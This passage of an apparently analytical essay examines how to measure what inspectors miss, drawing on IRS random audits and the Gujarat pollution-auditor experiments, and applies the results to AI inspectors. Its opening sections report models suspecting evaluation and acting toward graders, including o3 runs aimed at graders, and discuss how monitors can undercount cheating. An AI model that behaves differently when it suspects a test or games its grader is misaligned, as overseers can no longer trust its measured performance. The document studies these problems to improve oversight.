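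A screener who confiscates hundreds of water bottles gets no credit for them in this test. The test is therefore a useful defence against token violations, because a subject can raise the number of easy finds but can't use them to improve the inspector's result on hidden bombs. However, if the airport keeps using the same test pictures, screeners may learn to recognise them without getting better at finding bombs.

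AISI reports that its staff similarly adjusted their cheating monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much cheating it missed by running it on examples that people had identified by hand. But people may have found those examples because the cheating was obvious. If so, the monitor's miss rate for less obvious cheating would be higher than the estimate.

A few tests are not enough to show that misses are rare. If an inspector catches all 20 planted violations, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 300 tests and no misses, the upper limit falls to about 1%. These figures apply only to the kind of violation tested, so a supervisor needs enough tests of serious violations and can't make up the number with easy ones.

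Software makes this affordable. A model that keeps no memory of earlier sessions can also look afresh at accounts in which it has already found the fraud, which a person can't do. Researchers can therefore give the same model a serious violation once on its own and once beside an easy one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 30% to 40%, they would need about 350 files of each kind, or fewer if they used the same serious violations in both. By comparison, Luippold's study had 17 to 21 auditors in each group.

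The test should also check the reason for each alarm. If a file contains a minor flaw as well as the serious violation that was planted, a model that rejects it may have noticed only the minor flaw, so the tester should give credit only when the model's report identifies the planted violation. Some files should contain no planted violation, because otherwise a model that raised an alarm about everything would get a perfect score. Developers need to keep the test files out of the model's training data, or the test will measure how well the model remembers them.

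### When the model suspects a test

A known-answer test measures the miss rate accurately only if the inspector is as thorough on test cases as on real ones. Recent models often suspect they are being tested. In one AISI test before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

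When a model suspects a test, its good results are harder to interpret, even though suspicion does not prove that it changes its behaviour. In earlier tests, two other Claude models made no spontaneous attempt to sabotage research on AI safety, but AISI said it could not rule out that they had behaved differently because they knew about the evaluation. Both results concern a model's own conduct, and nobody has shown that a model inspecting other people's work searches harder when it suspects a test.

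If it did, the size of the error would depend on whether the model could tell tests from ordinary work. Suppose it misses 10% of serious violations when it suspects a test and 40% when it doesn't:

| Type of work | How often the model suspects a test | Serious violations missed |
|---|---|---|
| Known-answer tests | 96% | 11% |
| Ordinary work that looks real | 20% | 34% |
| Ordinary work that looks like a test | 96% | 11% |

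Known-answer tests mislead a supervisor when the inspecting model can tell them from real work. If such a model finds 100 serious violations in real files, a supervisor relying on the tests would estimate that about 113 exist, when the true number is about 152. A model that suspects a test almost all the time, including during real work, causes no such error. To work out how far the tests would mislead, researchers would need more than the 96% figure alone. They would also need to know how often the same model suspects a test during ordinary use.

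Supervisors can make test cases more realistic by building them from real files, with the usual length and irrelevant detail. They can also ask people to pick out the test files from a mixture of test and real ones. If people can do this easily, the model probably can too.

Asking the model whether it noticed a test is less reliable. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that the two o3 versions wrote about their graders in 30% to 32% of runs but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. They also cite an Anthropic result in which a monitor reading a model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the instructions nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. What a model writes can confirm that it has a grader in mind, but a lack of any mention is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

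Back-checks, in which a second inspector re-examines a random sample of the model's ordinary work, avoid much of the problem. The model has no test to detect because the files are real and the supervisor picks them only after the model has reviewed them. Back-checks take more work than planting violations because nobody knows the right answer in advance, and the second inspector can miss things too. They work best if the second inspector is a person or a very different kind of model.

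## Random tax audits and audit selection by machine learning

Back-checks on a random sample can show what a language model missed. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses random samples similarly. It mostly audits tax returns that look suspicious, but it also audits some at random to estimate how much tax people fail to pay. These random audits bring in little money and burden many honest people, and the IRS now does far fewer than it did in 2015.

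### How the IRS chooses whom to audit

The IRS runs its ordinary audits, which it calls operational audits, to collect unpaid tax. One of the systems that pick them, the Discriminant Function System (DIF), scores each return by how likely an audit is to significantly change the tax owed. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, explain that the IRS trains DIF on its random audits, not operational ones.

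A system trained only on operational audits would have no data on the kinds of return the IRS never audits. Suppose an agency has audited thousands of restaurants but no landlords. Its software can only extrapolate to landlords from restaurants. If it predicts that landlords are honest, the agency keeps auditing restaurants, and no audit tests the prediction. This is the same feedback loop that can send every patrol to one district, and a dishonest taxpayer could exploit it by making his return look like a landlord's.

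### The National Research Program

The IRS carries out its random audits through the National Research Program (NRP). Traditionally, it sorted individual returns into groups by features such as income, self-employment and tax credits, then drew some at random from each group. Examiners check almost every line of these returns, while operational audits concentrate on particular issues. The sample has shrunk a great deal, according to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress:

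| Tax year | Approximate number of returns in the sample |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 45,000 |
| 2006–2015 | 12,500–14,200 a year |
| 2016 | 3,400 |
| 2017 and 2018 | 4,000 a year |
| 2019 | 8,000 |
| 2020 | 1,500 |
| 2021 | 4,000 |

The IRS cut its sample from 14,200 returns to 4,000, which it attributes to declining resources. In 2024 its officials expected the sample to stay at 4,000. All else being equal, the smaller sample makes the margin of error almost twice as wide.

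The audits are also hard on the people selected. In each year from 2006 to 2014, about half of the audits changed the tax owed by less than $200. Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), an office within the IRS that represents taxpayers, calls the people selected "guinea pigs", because even those who have done everything right lose time and may have to pay for representation. A 1995 congressional hearing on an earlier version of the programme included a proposal to compensate them. This would be cheap because the sample is small. Paying 4,000 taxpayers $1,000 each would cost $4 million.

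### Weighting audits by the chance of selection

An agency can audit suspicious returns more often and still get an unbiased estimate, as long as every return has some chance of an audit and the agency knows what that chance is. It divides each audit's result by that return's chance of selection, a method called inverse-probability weighting.

Suppose there are only two taxpayers. A has hidden $800 of tax and B has hidden $100, so the true total is $900. The agency can do only one audit and suspects A, so it gives A an 80% chance of selection and B a 20% chance.

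| Taxpayer audited | Chance of selection | Tax found | Estimate of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | $800 | $800 ÷ 0.8 = $1,000 |
| B | 20% | $100 | $100 ÷ 0.2 = $500 |

Neither estimate is right, but their average over many repetitions is 0.8 × $1,000 + 0.2 × $500 = $900. Statisticians call such a method unbiased. If the agency always audited A, it would find $800 every time and learn nothing about B. No weighting could correct for that.

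The method stays unbiased even if the agency is badly wrong about B. If B has really hidden $10,000, the estimate is $1,000 when the agency audits A and $50,000 when it audits B. The average is $10,800, which is the true total, but four times out of five the agency would report less than a tenth of it. An unbiased method can be far off in any one year, especially when a taxpayer whose return looked harmless has hidden a large amount.

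The IRS deliberately includes extra high-income returns in its research sample, so it has to weight the results to represent all taxpayers. More than a tenth of the 2014 sample came from people with incomes of at least $1 million. Henderson and colleagues report average misreporting of $5,024 per return in that sample before weighting and $1,218 after.

### Collecting money and measuring evasion with the same audits

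Henderson and colleagues, some of whom work at the IRS, asked whether one set of audits could both recover money and estimate noncompliance across all returns. These goals conflict because auditing the returns that look worst recovers the most money but gives a poor picture of the rest.

They compared several ways of choosing returns. The simplest, called greedy selection, audits whichever returns a model predicts will bring in the most tax. Their own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, adds some chance. With 600 audits to assign, the version that recovered the most money works like this:

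1. A model trained on earlier audits predicts how much tax an audit of each return would recover.
2. The agency audits the 480 returns with the highest predictions.
3. The software turns the other predictions into scores. A setting controls how much a high prediction raises the score, from hardly at all to a great deal.
4. The software sorts these returns into groups with similar scores.
5. Each group gets a chance of selection in proportion to its average score, with a minimum so that none drops out.
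6. For each of the remaining 120 audits, the software draws a group using these chances, then picks a return at random from within it.
7. The agency divides each of the 120 results by that return's chance of selection. The 480 results from step 2 count once each, because those returns were certain to be picked. The model then learns from all the results.

If a group of 3,000 returns has a 10% chance of being picked in each of 120 draws, each return in the group has a 120 × 0.1 ÷ 3,000, or 0.4%, chance of being audited. Each audit from that group therefore represents 250 returns, so one unusual result can shift the whole estimate.

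Henderson and colleagues tested the methods on research audits from 2006 to 2014. They treated 80% of each year's sample as the whole country and used each method to choose 600 returns from it. They repeated the test 20 times, with a different 80% each time. The choices for the first two years were random, because audit results took a year to arrive. Examiners had already audited every return in the data, so the researchers could compare each estimate with the true average.

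| Method | Tax recovered | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimates | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Greedy with 10% random audits, estimate from the model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| The same audits, estimate from the random ones only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for more money | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
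| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for a steadier estimate | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Entirely random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

The bias is the estimates' average error, and the spread is their standard deviation across repetitions. The first five methods recovered such similar amounts that the differences may be due to chance. Random selection recovered less than a third as much. The loss from selecting at random depends on how well the alternative works, which is why researchers in Gujarat compared random factory inspections with those regulators chose.

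Greedy selection recovered surprisingly large amounts of money, even though it did not deliberately explore. Its predictions were often wrong, so it audited many ordinary returns anyway, and its random starting sample had already provided some information about all taxpayers. The taxpayers in the data also couldn't react to how audits were selected. Real taxpayers might notice which returns the IRS ignores, and Henderson and colleagues point out that people who know they won't be audited may stop complying, though they did not model this.

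The case for an unbiased estimate is also less clear-cut than it looks in the table. The typical error, counting both bias and spread, was 34% for the version of Adaptive Bin Sampling that recovered the most money, 27% for the steadier version, 21% for greedy selection, and 10% for greedy selection with some random audits and a model-based estimate. An agency that wanted the closest estimate for a single year would have done best with the last method.

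Henderson and colleagues still consider biased estimates unacceptable for many public purposes. They could measure the bias only because they had the true answer for every return, which a real agency wouldn't have. If taxpayers found a new way to cheat that the model didn't recognise, the bias could grow without anyone noticing. Random variation is easier to handle, because an agency can estimate its size and reduce it by averaging. If the errors in different years were independent, averaging four years would cut a spread of 31% to about 15%.

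The study also suggests that the IRS should not train its software on random audits alone. In the simulation, doing so reduced the tax recovered by between $1.3 million and $6.2 million. Operational audits provide more information about the worst returns, but the model needs random audits to learn about the rest.

### How the choice of goal changes who is audited

Software that predicts well can still send auditors to the wrong people if its goal is badly chosen. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. An earlier version of the study put the gap at 0.81 to 1.24 percentage points, according to Procedurally Taxing's *Racial Disparities in IRS Audits*.

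The IRS does not ask taxpayers their race, so it could not have used race to select them for audits, and the researchers had to estimate taxpayers' race. They had access to 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, mostly from 2014, according to the Star Tribune's *Black Americans are much more likely to face tax audits, study finds*.

Much of the disparity arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports low- and moderate-income workers. The credit is refundable, so if it exceeds the tax a claimant owes, the government pays out the difference. Black taxpayers made 21% of the claims but faced 43% of the audits of claimants, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Looking for Tax Money in All the Wrong Places*. Black claimants were therefore about 2.8 times as likely to be audited as other claimants, so the disparity can't be due only to Black taxpayers claiming the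 credit more often.

Elzayn and colleagues traced the gap among claimants largely to a policy of looking for people who claimed too much in refundable credits, rather than for other kinds of underpayment. 4taxfairness, in *Disproportionate IRS Auditing of Black Taxpayers Shows Importance of Expanded Enforcement*, an advocacy newsletter, contrasts choosing returns by the money at stake with choosing them by the likelihood of an error. An agency that wants to avoid audits that find nothing will prefer the second approach. Some invented figures for two people who both claim the credit show how much this matters:

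| | Claimant with a doubtful dependant | Claimant with business income |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an audit finds an error | 80% | 60% |
| Average tax recovered if it does | $3,000 | $8,000 |
| Average tax recovered per audit | $2,400 | $4,800 |
| Hours per audit | 2 | 16 |
| Average tax recovered per hour | $1,200 | $300 |

An agency would audit the first claimant if it wants few fruitless audits, or the second if it wants the most money per audit. But the first is also the better choice if staff time is the constraint, so telling an agency to recover the most dollars does not determine which claimant it should audit.

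Elzayn and colleagues examined what would happen if the IRS audited the same number of EITC claimants but chose them by their total underreported tax. A smaller share of the people audited would be Black, and the audits would detect more unpaid tax. More of the audits would concern business income and fewer would concern dependants. Each audit would cost more, so the IRS would need a larger budget or have to do fewer audits.

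Henderson and colleagues similarly found that software predicting how much tax an audit would recover brought in significantly more than software predicting only whether the audit would find over $200. The first program also chose people with higher incomes. The two programs used different statistical methods, so what they predicted may explain only part of the difference.

Credit claims take little work to check because most of the audits are done by letter and cover only one or two issues, as Kiplinger's *Fewer IRS Audits Doesn't Mean It's a Tax Cheat Free-For-All* explains. The IRS's own goal was enough to lead it to these cases without outside direction, just as their own goal led New York's narcotics officers to choose addicts over dealers.

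The IRS estimated that it wrongly paid out $21.4 billion in refundable credits in fiscal year 2024, according to Kiplinger. But in GAO's breakdown of the tax that individuals underreported each year from 2014 to 2016, the EITC accounted for $28 billion, while the income of sole proprietors, people who run a business on their own, accounted for $80 billion.

The no-change rate, which measures fruitless audits, can miss some of them. If a taxpayer never answers the IRS's letters, the agency can disallow the claim by default, and the audit counts as a change, even though the taxpayer may have been entitled to the money and missed the letter. GAO advised the IRS to exclude these default audits from the rate, according to Financial Planning's *IRS tax audits may show unintended racial, ethnic bias*. GAO also found that one selection program used some risk scores not updated since 2001.

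### Using AI to choose the research sample

Beginning with returns for 2019, the IRS has also used machine learning to choose its research sample. Models score each return for its risk of error and the amount of tax that might be at stake, and the IRS then draws two samples:

- The first has 1,500 returns. The IRS groups all returns by how much they might reveal about new or rarely seen kinds of error, then draws at random from each group, so every return has a chance.
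- The second has 2,500 of the remaining returns, which the IRS picks because an audit is likely to change the tax by a large amount. It skipped this sample for 2020 because of a pandemic backlog.

Only the first sample works like a traditional random one. Relying on 1,500 returns instead of 14,200 makes the margin of error about three times as wide, unless the models improve the sample enough to compensate. The number of EITC returns sampled has fallen from over 2,500 to under 500 a year. IRS officials told GAO they might fill such gaps with data from operational audits, but they would then have to correct for how the IRS chose those returns, a correction random audits don't need.

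GAO mainly criticized the IRS for not properly documenting the models. No set of documents contained everything an analyst would need to run them, and some documents contradicted each other. The IRS had also stopped using the traditional method after 2019 without a plan for evaluating the new one, which officials said they considered a pilot. Documentation matters for the estimate because an agency that can't reconstruct how it selected a return can't work out the return's chance of selection, and so can't weight it correctly.

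By August 2025, the IRS had completed three of the six improvements that GAO recommended, including the technical instructions for running the models. But in May 2025, officials said they had paused work on a process for validating the models because of other priorities.

Their October 2024 evaluation plan includes the number of audits that find nothing and the amount of tax the others recover. These measures suit operational audits but are risky for a research sample, which should find nothing wrong with most returns if most people are honest. If the IRS favoured whichever sample found the most, it would reward the models for avoiding honest taxpayers, and the research sample would become more like the operational audits. The plan also compares the predicted and actual numbers of fruitless audits, which is a better test because it rewards accuracy.

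### The missing estimate

The IRS uses the research audits to help estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay voluntarily and on time. Its latest estimate is $696 billion for 2022 (IRS, 2024). Johnson notes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that this estimate still relies on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016, which the IRS adjusted to match how people filed in 2022. Johnson, who started one of the IRS's research programmes, wants the agency to go back to publishing the estimates on schedule.

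The next update to the IRS tax gap estimate was due in autumn 2025 and had not appeared by 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*. Frank Bisignano, the IRS's chief executive, has questioned how useful the estimates are and wants to know how much of the gap is "addressable". Bell (2026), in *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount*, suspects that the administration is holding back the figure because tax collection may be falling, but admits this is a cynical view. The missing figure is for 2023, so it could not show the effect of later staff cuts, but researchers could compare later years with it.

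Those cuts reduced examination and collection staff from 27,217 in fiscal year 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026, according to CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35 percent in FY 2025*. Audit revenue fell from $10 billion to $6.5 billion in a year. Like a fall in a detection count, this doesn't show whether people are cheating more or less. The IRS's research division, which produces the tax gap estimates, also lost 63 employees who worked on AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

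Even without delays, random audits are too slow to give early warning of a new problem. The IRS published its tax gap estimate for 2014–2016 in October 2022. By mid-April 2026, 25 million people had claimed a new deduction for overtime pay. Holtzblatt (2026), in *The State of Federal Tax Administration in 2026*, considers that number high enough to raise concerns about mistakes and false claims. She expects the deduction to expire at the end of 2028, before Congress has reliable data on how many claims were valid.

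### What the examiner cannot find

A random audit can measure only the violations that an examiner can find. The research audits for 2014–2016 uncovered about $145 billion a year in tax that individuals had underreported. The IRS then compared the results of different examiners, estimated what a hypothetical best examiner would have found, and raised the figure to $278 billion. By that estimate, examiners missed 48% of the underreported tax overall and almost 60% for the income of sole proprietors.

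This adjustment can't account for errors that every examiner misses. It can also make the estimate too high if some examiners report errors that aren't there. It generally requires each examiner to have audited at least 15 returns with the same kind of income, which is harder with a smaller sample. When GAO asked staff in the division that carries out the audits about the method, they had not heard of it.

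A back-check would be a more direct test, but IRS officials said they could not audit the same taxpayer twice. In a pilot, they worked around this restriction by having two teams independently review the same returns from people with incomes above $30 million. One team specialised in very wealthy taxpayers and the other did the usual research audits. In the early results, the specialists generally identified different problems from the research examiners. If research examiners usually miss the problems that specialists find, the IRS's estimates leave them out, however carefully it draws the sample.

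Random selection also doesn't stop a taxpayer from offering a token violation once an audit begins. Someone with a secret offshore account could leave an inflated expense claim for the examiner to find. Examiners in research audits have to check almost every line of the return, so they can't stop after finding the expense claim, but the offshore account may not appear on any line.

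## Pollution auditors in Gujarat under changed incentives

Four economists in the Indian state of Gujarat could check pollution auditors' work by having the same factories measured again, because a factory goes on polluting after the auditor has left. The IRS could not check its examiners by auditing the same taxpayer twice. In Gujarat, a second team measured the same pollutants and found that auditors had reported many factories as within the legal limits when they were over them. Changing how auditors were chosen and paid, and checking their work, removed most of the false reports. In a second experiment, the economists found that sending government inspectors to factories at random did little good, because the inspectors were already better than chance at choosing which factories to visit.

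### How factories bought their audits

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 industrial plants. Since 1996, plants with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly audit. Under the original system, each of these plants hired and paid a private firm to do the audit. The firm visited three times a year, measured pollutants in water and air, and reported to the plant and the board. The board therefore relied on frontline auditors who depended on the plants for their income.

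In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in their study, would have cost roughly $800. Some auditors had probably skipped measurements and made up the results.

The board could strike off auditors who filed false reports, but its officials considered the audits so unreliable that they hardly reviewed them. Manufacturers went to court to have the scheme abolished, complaining that the board had never done anything with the reports. They lost in 2010, when the Gujarat High Court ordered the board to put the data to "meaningful use" (Harvard Kennedy School teaching case, 2016).

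### Changing who chose and paid the auditor

The first experiment covered all 473 small and medium-sized plants that needed a private audit in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers randomly placed 233 of them under new rules, while the other 240 kept the old system. The new rules made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
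2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, whatever the report said.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

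Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some plants under the old system. These visits did not affect anyone's pay, but they let the researchers compare reported pollution with measured pollution under both sets of rules.

### Readings just below the limit

The clearest sign of invented data was in the readings for particles from boiler chimneys. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of that limit, but only 19% of the back-check readings did. The auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the back-checks found 59%.

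Honest readings could also cluster just below a limit if plants spent only as much on pollution control as the law required, or if officials set the limit at a level that most plants could just meet. In either case, the back-check readings should have clustered there too. Very low readings were also more common in the back-checks than in the audits, so some auditors may have made clean plants look dirtier. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a number just under the limit was cheaper than taking a proper sample.

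Plants knew when the auditors were coming, so some may have run their filters or reduced production for the day. An honest auditor would then have recorded a low reading that a surprise visit could not reproduce. That could explain some of the gap between audits and back-checks, but not why so many readings landed in such a narrow range.

Across all the pollutants, the new rules closed most of the gap:

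| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings within the legal limit | 85% | 67% |
| Back-check readings within the legal limit | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80% under the new rules, but did not stop. Auditors still reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so the improvement did not come simply from more honest firms joining the scheme.

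### Cleaner plants that still broke the law

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants again. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, mainly because of less water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

Some plants were so far over the legal limit that they could pollute less and still break the law. For one common measure of organic waste in water, the limit was 30 milligrams per litre and the standard deviation was 203, so a plant could cut its pollution by twice the limit and still exceed it.

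The improvement seems to have come mostly from the dirtiest plants, which were also the most likely to face severe penalties if auditors reported accurately. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit. The estimate also depends heavily on a few plants. Capping the highest 1% of readings shrinks the reduction from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

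The researchers tentatively estimate the cost of the new rules at $1,300 per plant and the benefits of cleaner air and water at $7,300. Both figures rest on strong assumptions, and the cost estimate excludes some of what plants spent to reduce pollution.

### Which changes made the difference

All 233 plants got the full set of changes, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment, the central fund, the higher fee and the back-checks each contributed. Testing them separately would have required many more plants.

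The accuracy bonus started a year after the other new rules, so there is some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been drifting down, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. Plants under the old rules had no such jump. The bonus is the most likely cause, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else could have changed for those plants at the start of the year.

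The evidence on back-checks is weaker. Late in the experiment, firms reported more accurately at their old-system plants if one of those plants had recently been back-checked. They may have realised that any plant could get a surprise visit.

The changes are also likely to work better together than alone. An auditor who gets a higher fee without any checks can keep the money and go on inventing numbers. If back-checks are the only change, the plant can still hire a more lenient auditor next year. Random assignment prevents this, but an honest auditor still can't do the work if the fee doesn't cover the laboratory tests. A reformer who copied only the cheapest change would have little evidence that it would work.

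A careful auditor might have been able to cheat the accuracy bonus because of how it was calculated. The researchers subtracted each back-check reading from the auditor's reading, adjusted for how much that pollutant normally varied, and averaged the differences, so errors in opposite directions could cancel out. An auditor who reported one water pollutant a standard deviation too low and another a standard deviation too high would get the same score as one who reported both correctly. He could therefore hide a serious violation by exaggerating a trivial one. There is no sign that anyone did this. Averaging also smooths out ordinary changes in pollution between visits, but a regulator using such a bonus for years should also check the errors for each pollutant separately.

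### Extra inspections that did little

The board also sends its own inspectors to plants, and its officials normally decide which ones. The second experiment, run alongside the first, tested whether more of these inspections would reduce pollution. The researchers took 960 plants, including the 473 in the audit experiment, and randomly chose half for extra inspections, which doubled their inspection rate. Because the extra visits were assigned at random, officials could not concentrate them on the worst polluters.

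The results appear in Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, and in the *Supplement to “The Value of Regulatory Discretion”*. The extra inspections achieved much less than the audit reform:

| Effect on plants | Audit reform | Extra inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Average pollution, in standard deviations | −0.21 (± 0.10) | −0.02 (± 0.09) |
| Share of readings within the legal limit, in percentage points | +2.7 (± 2.7) | +3.7 (± 2.1) |

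Judging by the standard errors in brackets, only the fall in pollution after the audit reform is statistically significant at the usual threshold. The extra inspections may have persuaded a few plants slightly over the limit to comply, but they had no visible effect on the share of plants polluting at more than twice the limit.

The evidence suggests that officials did not ignore reports from the extra visits. Those deciding on penalties did not know which plants were in the experiment, and they treated similar findings much the same whether or not a plant was due for extra inspections.

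A better explanation is that the board was already visiting the worst polluters. Half of the plants normally got less than one inspection a year, while those the board expected to be dirtiest might get ten. Random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits officials chose. The board saved its harshest penalties for extreme violators, so most of the extra visits gave a plant little reason to spend money on new pollution-control equipment, which cost $17,000 on average.

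Officials seem to have relied partly on information missing from their own measurements. The researchers measured pollution at the end of the experiment without giving the board the results, then counted inspections over the following year at plants that had not been chosen for extra visits. Plants at five or more times the limit received about 0.67 more inspections than plants within it, compared with an average of 1.4. This held after the researchers accounted for the board's recent readings and penalties. Perhaps officials had heard complaints from neighbours or noticed a smell on the way to another factory. Software trained only on past readings would lack that information.

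### The cost of replacing judgement with chance

Duflo and colleagues built a mathematical model of how the board chose plants to inspect and how plants responded, and estimated some of its main quantities from the experiment. In their simulations, inspections chosen by the board reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. Random selection did similarly badly in the simulation of tax audits.

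This is a strong argument against making every inspection random, but a weaker one against making some random. Suppose each inspection the agency chooses removes three tonnes of pollution and each random one removes one tonne. An agency with 100 inspections removes 300 tonnes if it chooses them all and 100 if it chooses none. If it assigns ten at random, it removes 280 tonnes, a loss of about 7%. The true loss could be smaller, because the agency would presumably give up the ten inspections it expected to remove the least pollution.

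The threefold advantage is also an estimate from a model. The experiment did not compare plants that got visits chosen by the board with plants that got the same number of random visits. The advantage also depends on the board's priorities. If officials took bribes to stay away from the worst polluters, the visits they chose could do worse than random ones.

The model also leaves out the value of what the agency learns from a random visit. Duflo and colleagues found that the board had poor information about which plants were polluting, though it used that information well. Like the IRS's random audits, a few random visits could reveal dirty plants that inspectors rarely see, which would help the board choose which plants to inspect the next year.

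*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* used random visits in this way to study US workplace safety inspections. It found that randomly assigned inspections reduced serious injuries and illnesses by 9% over five years. A machine-learning model then used the results to predict where an inspection would help most. Choosing workplaces by these predictions could have prevented 66% more injuries at the inspected sites at no extra cost. The 66% figure is a projection, but the random inspections made it possible to estimate the effect of a visit.

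The case for giving inspectors discretion over where to look does not apply to what they record. In practice, Gujarat's auditors could choose what to record, and they used that freedom to hide violations. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found a similar pattern in car emissions tests, with a sharp drop in the number of results at the legal threshold. When the state tightened the standard, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

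### Did the reforms last?

The leaders of Gujarat's pollution board approved the new audit scheme in 2012 and put it into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that helped fund the research. The scheme assigned auditors at random, set their fees in advance and had academic experts recheck their work.

The state may not have adopted the whole package. IGC's *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution* describes the new payment rule as a central pool "and/or" fixed fees, so a plant could still be paying its auditor directly. That matters less if the plant can't choose the auditor or change the fee, but a plant that can delay payment still has some influence. Both organisations' lists of the reforms omit the accuracy bonus, which is the part with the best separate evidence.

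India has since taken up random assignment nationally. The Environment Audit Rules, which the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued on 29 August 2025, provide for random assignment of auditors, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. The audits are meant to supplement inspections by existing regulators. A government-appointed agency will certify auditors and monitor their performance, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*.

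Critics doubt that this will be enough. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility. Policy Circle says the rules' success will depend partly on the auditors' independence and on funding for routine compliance.

There seems to be no public study of whether Gujarat's audits stayed accurate after 2015, or whether the state still followed its own rules in 2026. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warned that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. Governments were persuaded to adopt the policy more widely, but the evidence that it reduces pollution still comes from measurements made in 2011.

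### Applying the lessons to an AI inspector

Neither experiment involved AI, so applying the results to it is an inference. The closest parallel is the operator, the company that runs the AI inspector and collects the fee. If factories could choose among operators, an operator whose model reported fewer violations would attract more customers. The operator could reduce reports without telling the model to lie, either by raising the level of suspicion needed for a report or by keeping whichever version of the model brought the fewest complaints.

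A regulator could assign operators at random and pay them from a central fund, much as Gujarat did with its auditors. This would remove the reward for leniency, but a newly assigned operator would not provide an independent judgment if every operator used the same underlying model. The regulator would also need to control which version of the model each operator used and what instructions the operator gave it.

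If developers train the model on ratings from the companies it inspects, it may learn the same leniency that Gujarat's plants used to pay auditors for. Rewarding it for agreeing with independent back-checks would be closer to Gujarat's accuracy bonus. Developers would need to score each finding separately, so that the model could not offset a missed leak by exaggerating a paperwork error.

Back-checks may also affect people and software differently. An auditor in Gujarat could become more careful as soon as he learned that someone might check his work. A model that nobody retrains will keep making the same mistakes however many back-checks it fails. The operator has to correct or replace it, so the regulator should make the operator's fee depend on the back-check results.

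Checking an AI inspector can be much cheaper than sending chemists to a factory. If a model gets 5% of its files wrong, a random sample of 100 files has a more than 99% chance of including at least one mistake, even if the model has inspected a million. The files also stay the same between the model's inspection and the recheck, while a chimney's emissions change from day to day.

Some false reports would go undetected however many times the paperwork was checked. If a factory's documents give its particle emissions as 140 milligrams and the legal limit is 150, every competent inspector who reads them will conclude that the factory complies. Software could detect that one auditor's readings fall just below the limit suspiciously often, but the auditor could then invent more varied numbers. Someone would still have to take a sample from the chimney or install a sensor that the factory can't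 tamper with.

Back-checks also would not expose a token violation that really took place. But Gujarat's auditors had a fixed list of pollutants to measure, so, like the examiners in the IRS's research audits, they were not supposed to stop after one finding. A regulator could give an AI inspector a much longer list at little extra cost. The plant's best remaining option would be to hide something not on the list, such as a second waste pipe. An inspector free to follow up a neighbour's complaint would be more likely to find it.
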